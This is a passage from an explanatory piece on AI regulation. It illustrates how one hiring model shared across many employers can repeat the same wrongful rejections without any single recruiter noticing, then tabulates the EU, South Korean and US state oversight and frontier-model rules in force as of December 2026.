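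Human oversight can miss this kind of harm too. Suppose a good applicant applies to 20 employers whose tools each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If the tools make independent mistakes, the chance that all 20 reject her is practically zero. If they all use the same model and share its mistakes, the chance is 10%. Out of 10,000 good applicants, all 20 employers would then reject the same 1,000, but each recruiter would see only their own employer's rejections, which would look ordinary.

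If a bias that spread in this way counted as a systemic risk in the EU, the developer would have to address the fault in the model, which no recruiter can do. But discrimination is not among the four risks the Code of Practice specifies, so the outcome would depend largely on whether developers looked for it. It would be simpler to require software companies to pass evidence of repeated errors to the model's developer, and the developer to warn its other customers.

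The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Who has the duty | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, human oversight | Listed use or regulated product | Provider and deployer | During use; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Override of the output; corrective orders and fines |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Model's developer | Before and after release; since August 2025 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model; fines |
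| South Korea, high-impact AI | Serious effect on life, safety or rights | Company operating the AI | During use; since January 2026 | Corrective orders; most fines deferred |
| South Korea, high-performance AI | At least 10^26 FLOP | Developer | Throughout the system's life; since January 2026 | Corrective orders; most fines deferred |
| California, automated decisions | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Business using the technology | Before and after the decision; from January 2027 for existing systems | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
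| California, New York and Illinois, frontier models | More than 10^26 operations | Developer | At release and after incidents; California since January 2026, the others from January 2027 | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developer, with more duties for larger companies | Before and after release; not law | Suspension of the model; civil and criminal penalties |
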